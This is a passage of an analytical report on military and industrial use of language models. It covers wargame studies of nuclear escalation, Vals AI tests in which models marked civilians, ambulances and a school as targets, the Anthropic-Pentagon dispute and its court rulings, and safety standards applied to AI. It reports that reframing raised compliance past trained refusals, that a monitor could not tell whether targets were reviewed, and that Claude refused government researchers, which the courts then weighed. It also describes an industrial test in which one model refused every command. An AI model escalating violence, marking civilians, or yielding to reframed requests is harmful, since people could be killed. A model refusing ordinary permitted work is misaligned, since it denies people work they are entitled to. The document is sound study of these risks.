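Each model took a side 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so 7 per cent in the last column means one game and 14 per cent means two. GPT-5.2 did not choose strategic nuclear war in either of the two games recorded for it there. Payne's software occasionally replaced a model's action with a more violent one to imitate accidents, and it did so in both games. GPT-5.2 had picked a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini was the only model that started a strategic nuclear war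 on purpose, and it did so once.

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. In Payne's paper, 95 per cent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts. Axios' claim may still be close to the truth. The paper's table implies that 32 of the 42 sides used battlefield nuclear weapons, which would mean they were used in at least 16 of the 21 games, and Payne wrote in a blog post that they were used in almost all games.

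The list of actions included eight forms of accommodation or withdrawal, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in the 21 games, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of all actions. When the models de-escalated, they used less violence but made no concessions.

Payne's result for GPT-5.2 under time pressure is probably the most important one for anyone testing such a system, because a tester who ran only the games without a deadline would have picked GPT-5.2 as the safest of the three models. In those nine games, it used battlefield nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and never won. In the twelve games with a deadline, it used them every time it played and won 75 per cent. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effects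 of the two.

### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and the data company Scale AI, used single multiple-choice questions instead of a long game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

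In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM, from another Chinese developer). Nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation, in 58 per cent of answers, and also the most likely to recommend using a nuclear weapon, in 1.9 per cent. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

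All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, but even a fairly consistent model can score this low. A model that gives the same answer 85 per cent of the time will give it five times running in 44 per cent of cases (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). The researchers also shuffled the options each time, which may have lowered agreement because models tend to pick options in certain positions in a list. Still, a general who got a different recommendation on one try in seven, with no new facts, would have good reason to ask what the recommendation was based on.

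GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so a rough comparison is possible. No model in the benchmark recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9 per cent of its escalation answers. If GPT-5.2 had run that risk independently on each of the roughly 16 turns in an average game of Payne's, it would have used a nuclear weapon in about 26 per cent of games. It did so in 64 per cent. Much of the gap probably comes from the game, which had an opponent that retaliated, a running balance of territory and a winner at the end. Neither figure is therefore a general rate of nuclear use for GPT-5.2, and it is doubtful that a single rate exists.

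### Marking targets

Thousands of officers work on ordinary targeting, far more than will ever advise on nuclear war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) introduces a benchmark for ordinary targeting and tests GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated conflicts. The benchmark measures how often a model attacks civilian targets and how often it attacks dual-use ones, which would include a power station supplying both a barracks and a town. It also records the average and highest number of civilian deaths that a model accepts in its strikes. Separate measures are useful because a model that never picks a hospital would pass on the legal "red line" but could still kill many civilians by bombing legitimate targets in crowded streets.

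Drinkall's models chose targets in a simulation. The most recent experiment, Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (17 November 2026), used pictures. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested 14 current models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They asked the models for the information that a weapon, or the person in charge of one, would need before a strike, but not to decide on strikes, which models typically refuse to do.

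For the drone test they built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, soldiers, journalists, medics and civilians, and saved images from almost 200 camera positions. Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one military target in 71 per cent of its responses and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in 79 per cent, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. GPT-6 Astra did so in only 6 per cent, according to CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026). These percentages measure willingness regardless of accuracy, since a box around an ambulance counts the same as a box around a tank. Vals AI reports that models often mistakenly marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated, and in one scene Opus 5.5 drew boxes around about 14 civilians.

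In another test, models reported whether they could see people in drone images. After each positive report, the researchers simulated a strike and showed the model a picture of the aftermath. Most models carried on, but Opus 5.5 and Astra usually stopped after a few rounds. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* describes one run in which Opus 5.5, before stopping, had helped find four adults, either civilians or surrendering soldiers, and two small children.

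The satellite test used real pictures of Minab, where American missiles had hit the primary school in February. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports that the pictures dated from 2024 and 2025 and that one showed children in a playground. When asked to mark military targets, Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of responses, twice the rate of any model from another company. OpenAI's three models never marked it.

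Across the tests, models complied more often after the researchers changed how they framed the task, and the increase was largest among models that had mostly refused. No automated filter blocked any request. So the refusals that developers train into their models are a weak restraint, at least against someone trying to get past them. CNews reports that Vals AI told the largest American developers about the problem on 1 November, two weeks before publishing, and that one of them called it among the most serious gaps in its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding protections. These will help with models that run on the companies' own servers, but not with open-weight models, including those among the 14 tested.

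### What 69 per cent of 32 trials supports

The 69 per cent comes from 22 responses out of 32, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. With so few trials, the estimate is imprecise. The standard error of a proportion p measured over n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.69 × 0.31/32), or about 0.082. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 16 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 53 to 85 per cent. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 51 to 82 per cent.

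Opus 5.5 very likely marks this school more than half the time under these conditions, but the figure of 69 per cent is imprecise. With a different framing the count was 23 out of 32, and a difference of one response is not meaningful. The gap between Opus 5.5 and its rivals is more meaningful, because the next company's best-known failure rate can have been no more than about 11 in 32, and a difference of 11 responses would rarely arise by chance. OpenAI's zeros don't show that its models never mark the school, since a model that did so 9 per cent of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 32 trials without doing it.

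The interval also applies only to this school, because all 32 trials concerned it. More trials on the same school would narrow the interval but would not show how Opus 5.5 treats schools in general. Testing that would require many schools, some beside bases and some not, and a few bases that look like schools. The result also does not show that a model picked the target in February, when Opus 5.5 had not yet been released.

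### From the game to the battlefield

Sceptics have several good reasons to doubt that these results apply to war. One is that the models were playing a part. A model told that it leads a declining superpower may write what the leader in a thriller would do, and nobody dies if it is wrong. But an army's instructions to a model are also a framing, and it would be optimistic to assume that this framing is safe. Framing changed the results in nearly all of these studies. Jensen and colleagues added sentences to raise the pressure, which made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often. They also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

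The choice of scenario also affects the results. Payne's crises include fear of a first strike and the survival of a regime, and Vals AI picked Minab because people had already made a catastrophic mistake there. Hard cases are useful for finding faults, but the resulting rates can't be applied to routine work.

A bigger gap is the lack of human players. Payne calls his rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but this compares a game with decisions by leaders who would have had to live with the consequences. The proper comparison is with people playing the same game, which Lamparth and colleagues made in 2024 using national security experts and a crisis between the United States and China. Payne writes that the models were "significantly more aggressive", while Jensen and colleagues write only that they can be. A similar test for the Minab pictures would give trained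 analysts the same images and instructions. Some might also mark the school, which American targeting staff did approve as a target, though from older data.

Vals AI tested commercial models, and UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets* points out that armed forces may get different versions. Extra training on military images would presumably teach a model not to mark ambulances as targets. It might also remove the model's refusals, since a military customer would regard them as a fault. General models are too slow and too large to guide most drones. Vals AI sees a more immediate risk that somebody will use them to label large amounts of combat video, then train smaller targeting systems on it. If the labels are wrong, a drone's small image recogniser could learn to target ambulances, and an investigator who later examined the drone would find no language model in it.

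People who see the experiments as a warning can reply that the unpredictability is the problem, whatever the exact rates. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that language models produce answers by statistical inference, so some margin of error is unavoidable. Küsters and Conradie, in *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, see no reason for complacency in either the simulations or the live operations.

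As it stands, the argument from unavoidable error would also rule out using soldiers, because they make unavoidable errors too. It is more convincing when nobody knows the pattern of the errors. A commander can plan around a sensor that fails in fog, but could hardly have planned around GPT-5.2's change of behaviour under a deadline before anyone had discovered it.

Random errors are easier to handle because an operator can ask the model the same question five times and refer it to a person if the answers differ. Taking a majority vote instead would make the Minab error more common. If a model marks the school 69 per cent of the time, independently on each try, the majority will favour marking it in about 82 per cent of groups of five.

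### Who has to see the results

Poor test results restrain adoption only if someone with the power to stop a system has to look at them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, confirm that Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that only advises on targets, so the directive's senior reviewers do not have to see a result like the one from Minab. According to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), the United States urged states in a 2023 political declaration to make the methods, data and documentation behind military AI open to audit. The intended auditors, however, were each country's own defence officials.

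The law of war applies no matter who reads the test results. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) discusses the strike in terms of the duty to verify targets. A commander who knew that a model usually marks a particular school as military could hardly claim to have met that duty by relying on the model alone. This gives test results some weight, but it is also a reason for headquarters staff in a hurry not to ask for them.

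American forces used language models to identify and rank targets in Iran, according to *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026), which finds that adoption has far outpaced the ability to test the models for real conditions. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 seems to accept this. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by the blog Intelligibberish, 2026), where imperfect alignment means that a model does not reliably do what its users intend. Maven's image recognition was already in service with an accuracy of about 60 per cent. Poor reliability has done almost nothing to prevent what the first reading of the claim describes, a language model taking part somewhere in lethal action.

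It has more effect on the second reading, in which the model selects and attacks targets by itself. The directive's testing requirements then apply, and an error can kill someone before a person catches it. Friendly troops are often nearby, so even a commander who is indifferent to civilian deaths has reason to care whether a drone can recognise his own vehicles. Suppliers have their own reasons for caution. Anthropic, for example, refuses to let Claude power fully autonomous weapons, citing unreliability.

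### How long unreliability lasts

The objection that today's models are unreliable weakens as they improve, and they are improving quickly. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) reports that on some military and intelligence tasks, models in the company's evaluations did work that once required scarce, highly trained experts. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that AI could reduce how often targets are misidentified, and describes systems that pause an attack when they detect civilians or the symbols on a protected building. If models come to make fewer such mistakes than people do, reliability will become an argument for using them.

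More capable models do not always behave better, however. In the satellite test, the share of responses in which Claude marked any target rose from 6 per cent with Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, to 92 per cent with Opus 5.5. Over the same period, the share for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 per cent. Vals AI's researchers link the change in Claude to a new version of Anthropic's document on how the model should behave, which they say drops the earlier emphasis on peacefulness. Whatever the cause, an army that had tested Opus 4.5 would have known very little about how Opus 5.5 would behave.

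Proving that a model is reliable also gets harder as the standard rises. Showing that Scout AI's system works 95 per cent of the time would take 59 successes in a row. Showing 99 per cent would take 299, and 99.9 per cent would take 2,995. If each trial needs a different town, with its own schools and bases, 2,995 trials would take years, and a supplier may release several new models in that time. Transformer compares this with Waymo's driverless cars, which needed millions of miles of driving data and supervised evaluation, and still work only in limited areas that the company has carefully mapped. Nobody has done the same for autonomous weapons, and an enemy will change the streets after they are mapped.

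The restraint could therefore last several years after the models become reliable if somebody with authority insists on proof. If nobody does, it will last only until the models impress the commanders who try them, which could easily happen before the models are reliable enough. The restraint may end within a few years for weapons used against ships or aircraft in open areas, where there is less to confuse with a target. It should last longer for weapons used in towns, mostly because mistakes there are much harder to rule out.

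## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

In February 2026 Anthropic acted on the unreliability of its own product and refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by trying to remove the company from its supply chain, and two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether it could. The dispute is the best test so far of whether a supplier's refusal can slow a military down.

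### From a contract to a ban

Most of what is known about the negotiations comes from evidence summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users already had their own version of Claude, with looser terms than ordinary customers get. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see what the military asked Claude nor enforce the limits technically.

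That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" term in all its contracts for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good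 conscience" provide that kind of access.

On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. Two days later the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems.

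The negotiations continued throughout. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official dealing with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft contract and said "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier Michael had written the memo describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security.

### The argument about who decides

Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough for them and a mistake could have grave consequences. He did not reject such weapons on principle. In the statement quoted by Transformer, he said they "may prove critical for our national defense" and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

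His objection to mass surveillance would apply even to a perfect model. He argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address, so allowing every lawful use would allow too much. Anthropic's exclusion for weapons was also stricter than the Pentagon's own rules, since Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve a weapon that runs on Claude and picks its own targets. The company could also say that it was asking for little. Amodei said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

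The Pentagon's main argument was that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, within the law, and that nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier added its own exclusions, a commander would have to satisfy several companies' terms, and such terms are unclear in borderline cases. For example, a ship's defence gun such as Phalanx might or might not count as lethal autonomous warfare. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but an officer under missile attack has no time to make that call.

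The Pentagon also worried that the model itself might refuse a request. If Claude did so during a battle, people could die before anyone found a way around the refusal. Nobody can find all of a model's trained refusals by inspecting its parameters. Government lawyers told the California court in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them the way it evaluates hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*).

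This worry is reasonable, but it applies to other AI companies as well as Anthropic. The Pentagon conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than any other opaque AI model. It also stopped defending Michael's claim that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access a model after delivering it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it.

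The argument about who decides is more persuasive, and it gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from another company. It is a much weaker justification for Hegseth's order, which on its face would have stopped a company that makes boots for the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The 2010 law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that it was aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company does not become an adversary by arguing openly about its contract. The law also required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures, and she found no sign that he had done so. For example, the Pentagon could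 have used its ordinary power to stop buying the product, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

Lin also found that the government had breached the Constitution by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before acting and by punishing the company for its criticism of the government. Her evidence for the punishment included Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

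The other law, from 2018, is broader. According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, it covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's decision under this law by 2 to 1 on 25 September. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse something, whatever its motives.

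Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a risk of this kind (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). He noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one case, Claude refused to answer researchers at a government agency (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Lin had considered what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and had given it little weight. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the military one, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

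The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent. She had been sceptical from the start, while her colleagues had emphasised unpredictability. At the hearing in May, Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted as well as about the wording of the statutes. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for Anthropic's views on AI. The timing gives this some support, because the Pentagon had been asking for the term since the autumn and had required it of all suppliers since January. But a dispute over one contract does not explain why the federal housing finance agency also had to stop using Claude, or why contractors had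 to cut ties that had nothing to do with the military. Both judges may have been right about the orders they reviewed. Lin reviewed the sweeping public orders by Trump and Hegseth as well as a formal determination, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, if necessary before all its judges. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*)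 thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. No decision seems to have appeared by early December. In the California case, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), but it is unclear whether the government has done so.

For now, Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own contracts. According to the analysis on Mondaq, a contractor has to remove Claude only when a contracting officer says so in writing, and only from its work on that contract. Steptoe noted that by 19 October the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly. The Pentagon had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end everything it does with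 Anthropic, and has apparently not said whether it met that deadline.

### What the other suppliers did

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order. The agreement barred the use of OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", a limit that looked much like Anthropic's. OpenAI says it will enforce this by running its models only in data centres, never on the weapon itself. The reasoning is that a weapon can't be fully autonomous if it depends on a link the enemy can cut.

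Anthropic rejects this reasoning, according to Transformer. Drones on a battlefield can connect to data centres through networks of other machines, and armies will want to keep that connection for as long as they can. Much of the target selection can also happen before launch. If a model in a data centre picked every target on a list and simple drones then hit them, OpenAI would have kept its promise about where the model runs, even though the model had chosen who was attacked.

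OpenAI also says that a person will stay in control of weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it can largely decide how strict this limit is. A source familiar with the negotiations told The Verge that the software OpenAI uses to monitor its models could not tell whether anyone had reviewed a target. The source also said OpenAI would not be allowed to block a use that the government considered legal. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he runs a rival company. The full contract is not public, so outsiders can't determine how strong the safeguards are.

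OpenAI's rule is looser than Anthropic's strict one, but OpenAI has some means of enforcing it because it can update its monitoring. Anthropic had no way to enforce its rule. The Pentagon signed a contract with a stated limit on autonomous weapons on the same day that it punished Anthropic for insisting on one. This suggests that it objected less to the limit than to a supplier deciding what the limit meant.

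After its employees protested against Project Maven, Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025 but still withdrew from the drone-swarm contest a year later. A company can therefore decline to take part in a particular project without a public pledge, but without one it can also change its mind more quietly. xAI does not seem to have objected to the "any lawful use" term.

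Employees have been less willing than their companies to go along with the Pentagon. According to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court in a brief that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the dangers of AI. Neither brief seems to have changed what the employees' companies sell to the Pentagon. The 2018 protest at Google changed what that company sold, but it did not stop Maven.

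### When a refusal causes delay

A refusal delays a weapon if the available substitutes are worse, if switching to them is slow or expensive, or if the other suppliers refuse as well. Even then, the model has to be what the project is waiting for. Suppose the next-best supplier is four months behind and switching takes six months. If both clocks run at the same time, the army loses six months. But if the drone that will carry the model needs two more years of work anyway, the refusal costs the army nothing. (These numbers are invented.)

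Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon found Claude hard to replace. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it, which would be odd if many other vendors could match it. Michael was still trying to close a deal after the designation. In April, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was promoting for defensive cybersecurity.

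None of this shows that Claude is hard to match at choosing drone targets, but tests by Vals AI suggest that a substitute can be worse in an unexpected way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra marked military targets far less often than Claude Opus 5.5 did. OpenAI signed the contract, yet its model declines the work more often, at least in the commercial version. OpenAI could presumably train a military version to comply, which would take time but probably not years.

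Replacing Claude was harder at the Pentagon than at some civilian agencies. The Treasury removed it within a week, and one of Anthropic's partners moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days, and trade associations told the court that their members had to re-engineer what they sold to the military. Any replacement also had to pass security tests and evaluations before it could be used in operations.

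The disruption to the military's use of Claude came mostly from the Pentagon's own ban, and it almost entirely affected work that Anthropic was happy to permit, such as intelligence analysis and planning. American forces kept using Claude for such work in the Iran war, which began the day after Trump's order. The Pentagon is not known to have had any autonomous weapons running on Claude that it would have needed to move to another model.

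Anthropic's refusal had the least effect on the other suppliers, though its effect on them probably matters most, because an army needs only one supplier to agree. If an army can buy from four companies, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing, all four will refuse only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The odds are worse if it can use an open-weight model, since nobody has to agree to its use. In reality the companies' decisions are not independent, because one company's refusal can encourage competitors to refuse too or give them a chance to win the customer. OpenAI took the Pentagon's business, though it asked for limits of its own.

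The Pentagon's response probably made other refusals less likely. Lin thought the Pentagon presumably punished Anthropic publicly so that other AI companies and defence contractors would see it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling adds to the threat, because a supplier now risks exclusion for its safety training or contract terms even if the supplier means no harm. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

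The government's lawyers, however, pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing in the spring. Lin gave these reports little weight because her preliminary injunction had been limiting the damage since March, but they suggest that a company with enough civilian customers can survive a refusal. A startup that depends on defence contracts could not survive one. Scout AI, for example, relies largely on such contracts, apart from its investors' money.

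Anthropic's refusal has not kept language models out of lethal action, which Anthropic never tried to do. It may have delayed by a few months a weapon that uses a language model to select its own targets, but quite possibly it caused no delay. The refusal could have more effect if such weapons are nearly ready while the companies with the best models still object. But Anthropic objects only because today's models are unreliable, so its objection will lapse once it decides that a later model is good enough. A rule requiring every supplier to prove reliability would last longer, because the Pentagon could not avoid it by switching vendors.

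## Safety rules for AI in power plants and factories

Owners of refineries, power stations and chemical plants already have to show that equipment is reliable, whoever made it, before lives depend on it. A failure at such a plant can kill many people, so the industry's treatment of language models is a useful comparison for weapons.

The main government advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in December 2025 with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as valves, dams and traffic lights.

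CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can make up plausible falsehoods and AI may be too unreliable to make critical industrial decisions by itself. "Safety" here means preventing physical harm, so the models can still be used for other work. According to CISA, they typically run on a company's business network, sometimes using data copied from the plant, while simpler predictive models run closer to the machinery and look for signs of a failing pump. CISA also tells owners to limit AI's control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

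The guidance is voluntary. The National Security Agency, which co-signed it, is part of the Pentagon, and a month later the Pentagon's own AI strategy put speed first.

### How a component earns a safety function

Engineers start with a hazard analysis, in which they estimate what could go wrong, how often and how badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pressure in a chemical reactor would reach bursting point once every ten years if nothing intervened, and the company will tolerate one burst in 20,000 years. The reactor's protection then has to cut the risk by a factor of 2,000. A relief valve that fails one time in ten cuts it by a factor of ten. An automatic shutdown system has to provide the remaining factor of 200, so it may fail at most once in every 200 emergencies.

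The shutdown system is separate from the computers that run the plant day to day and usually has its own sensors and valves, so it should still work if those computers fail or a language model gives them a bad instruction. A failure of the shutdown system counts as dangerous if it keeps the system from stopping the plant in an emergency, because that can kill people. Stopping the plant for no reason is expensive but doesn't count as a dangerous failure.

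The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. The shutdown system in the example needs level 2. For functions that work continuously rather than only in an emergency, the standard limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. The last two columns of the table show how long a function would have to run without failure to demonstrate, with 95 per cent confidence, that it meets each hourly limit.

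| Level | Failures when called on | Dangerous failures in continuous use | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1 in 10 | Under 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | Under 1 in 100 | Under 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | Under 1 in 1,000 | Under 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | Under 1 in 10,000 | Under 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 |

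### Thirty million hours

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million hours takes about 30 million hours without a failure. That would take one unit 3,400 years, or 1,000 units running at once 3.4 years. The requirement follows from the probability of seeing no failures in T hours at a rate λ, which is e^(−λT) and falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* gives the same multiple of three for 95 per cent confidence, and 4.6 for 99 per cent. A single dangerous failure during that time raises the requirement to about 47 million hours, and this figure holds only if nobody changes the software afterwards.

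The thousand units also have to run in the conditions in which the system will be used. A thousand copies in identical, well-run factories would accumulate hours quickly but might never encounter the unusual fault that matters. For a shutdown system that acts only in emergencies, hours without an emergency are almost no evidence that it works, so testers count emergencies instead. Demonstrating Level 3 then takes about 3,000 successful responses in a row, which is feasible if realistic simulations count.

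Nobody approves ordinary safety software on hours of testing alone. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that even IEC 61508 acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) observes that software in the most critical roles usually lacks a rigorous numerical demonstration of its reliability. Engineers rely heavily on how they built the software. They write down what a short program must do, check the code against that description and test each part.

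This approach mostly doesn't work for a language model, because nobody wrote a specification for its billions of parameters and no reviewer can trace what each one does. It would be unfair to hold the 3,400 years against a conventional shutdown program, which has other evidence in its favour, but a language model has much less of it.

*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sorts AI into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I systems with existing safety standards. Class II systems need extra methods, and nobody knew a sufficient method for Class III when the report appeared. ISO and IEC don't mention language models, but they consider deep-learning models, which include language models, more likely to fall into Class II or III. A plant may use AI of any class if the AI is separated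 well enough that it can't affect a safety function.

The current, second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for a new one. The draft of the first part, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers Class I, and Class II if developers also meet a companion specification. It leaves out Class III, but BSI's draft of the software part mentions that class in less clear wording, so it is too early to say that the new edition will exclude it. The companion specification was also unfinished in April 2026, when its part with worked examples was still a committee draft, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*.

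### Why a new version starts the count again

Operating hours are evidence only about the version of a system that ran them. ISO/IEC warns that continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier checks, because its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. With conventional software, engineers can often see which lines have changed and work out which tests to repeat. Retraining a language model can change any of its answers, including those to questions the developer did not mean to affect. For example, Vals AI found that a later version of Claude was much more willing to mark military targets than an earlier one.

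If a supplier releases a new model every four months, each version is the latest for about 2,900 hours. The owner would need more than 10,000 units to collect 30 million hours in that time. A plant can instead keep using one version, which is easiest if the model runs on the plant's own computers. With 1,000 units, that version would be more than three years old by the time it qualified, and the owner would have to pass up every newer model that looked better.

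Some evidence from the old version probably carries over, since the new version often resembles it. But there is no agreed way to decide how many of the old version's operating hours should count, and a tenfold error in that estimate is as large as the gap between one safety level and the next.

### Language models near the controls

Some developers have given AI more direct control than CISA advises. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) cites a spray-coating machine whose settings a language model changes directly. The design has no safety check between the model and the controller, though the machine's developers say they could add one.

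Taukoor and colleagues tested whether models could act as that check. They wrote 15 pairs of cases in which the same command was safe in one situation and unsafe in the other. For example, a command to run a machine at 100 revolutions per minute was safe if the light beam guarding the machine was unbroken and unsafe if somebody had interrupted it. None of the four models could reliably tell the cases apart without being told the state of the machine. One model allowed every command and got 34 per cent of the answers right. Another refused every command and got 66 per cent right, but only because most of the commands in the test were unsafe.

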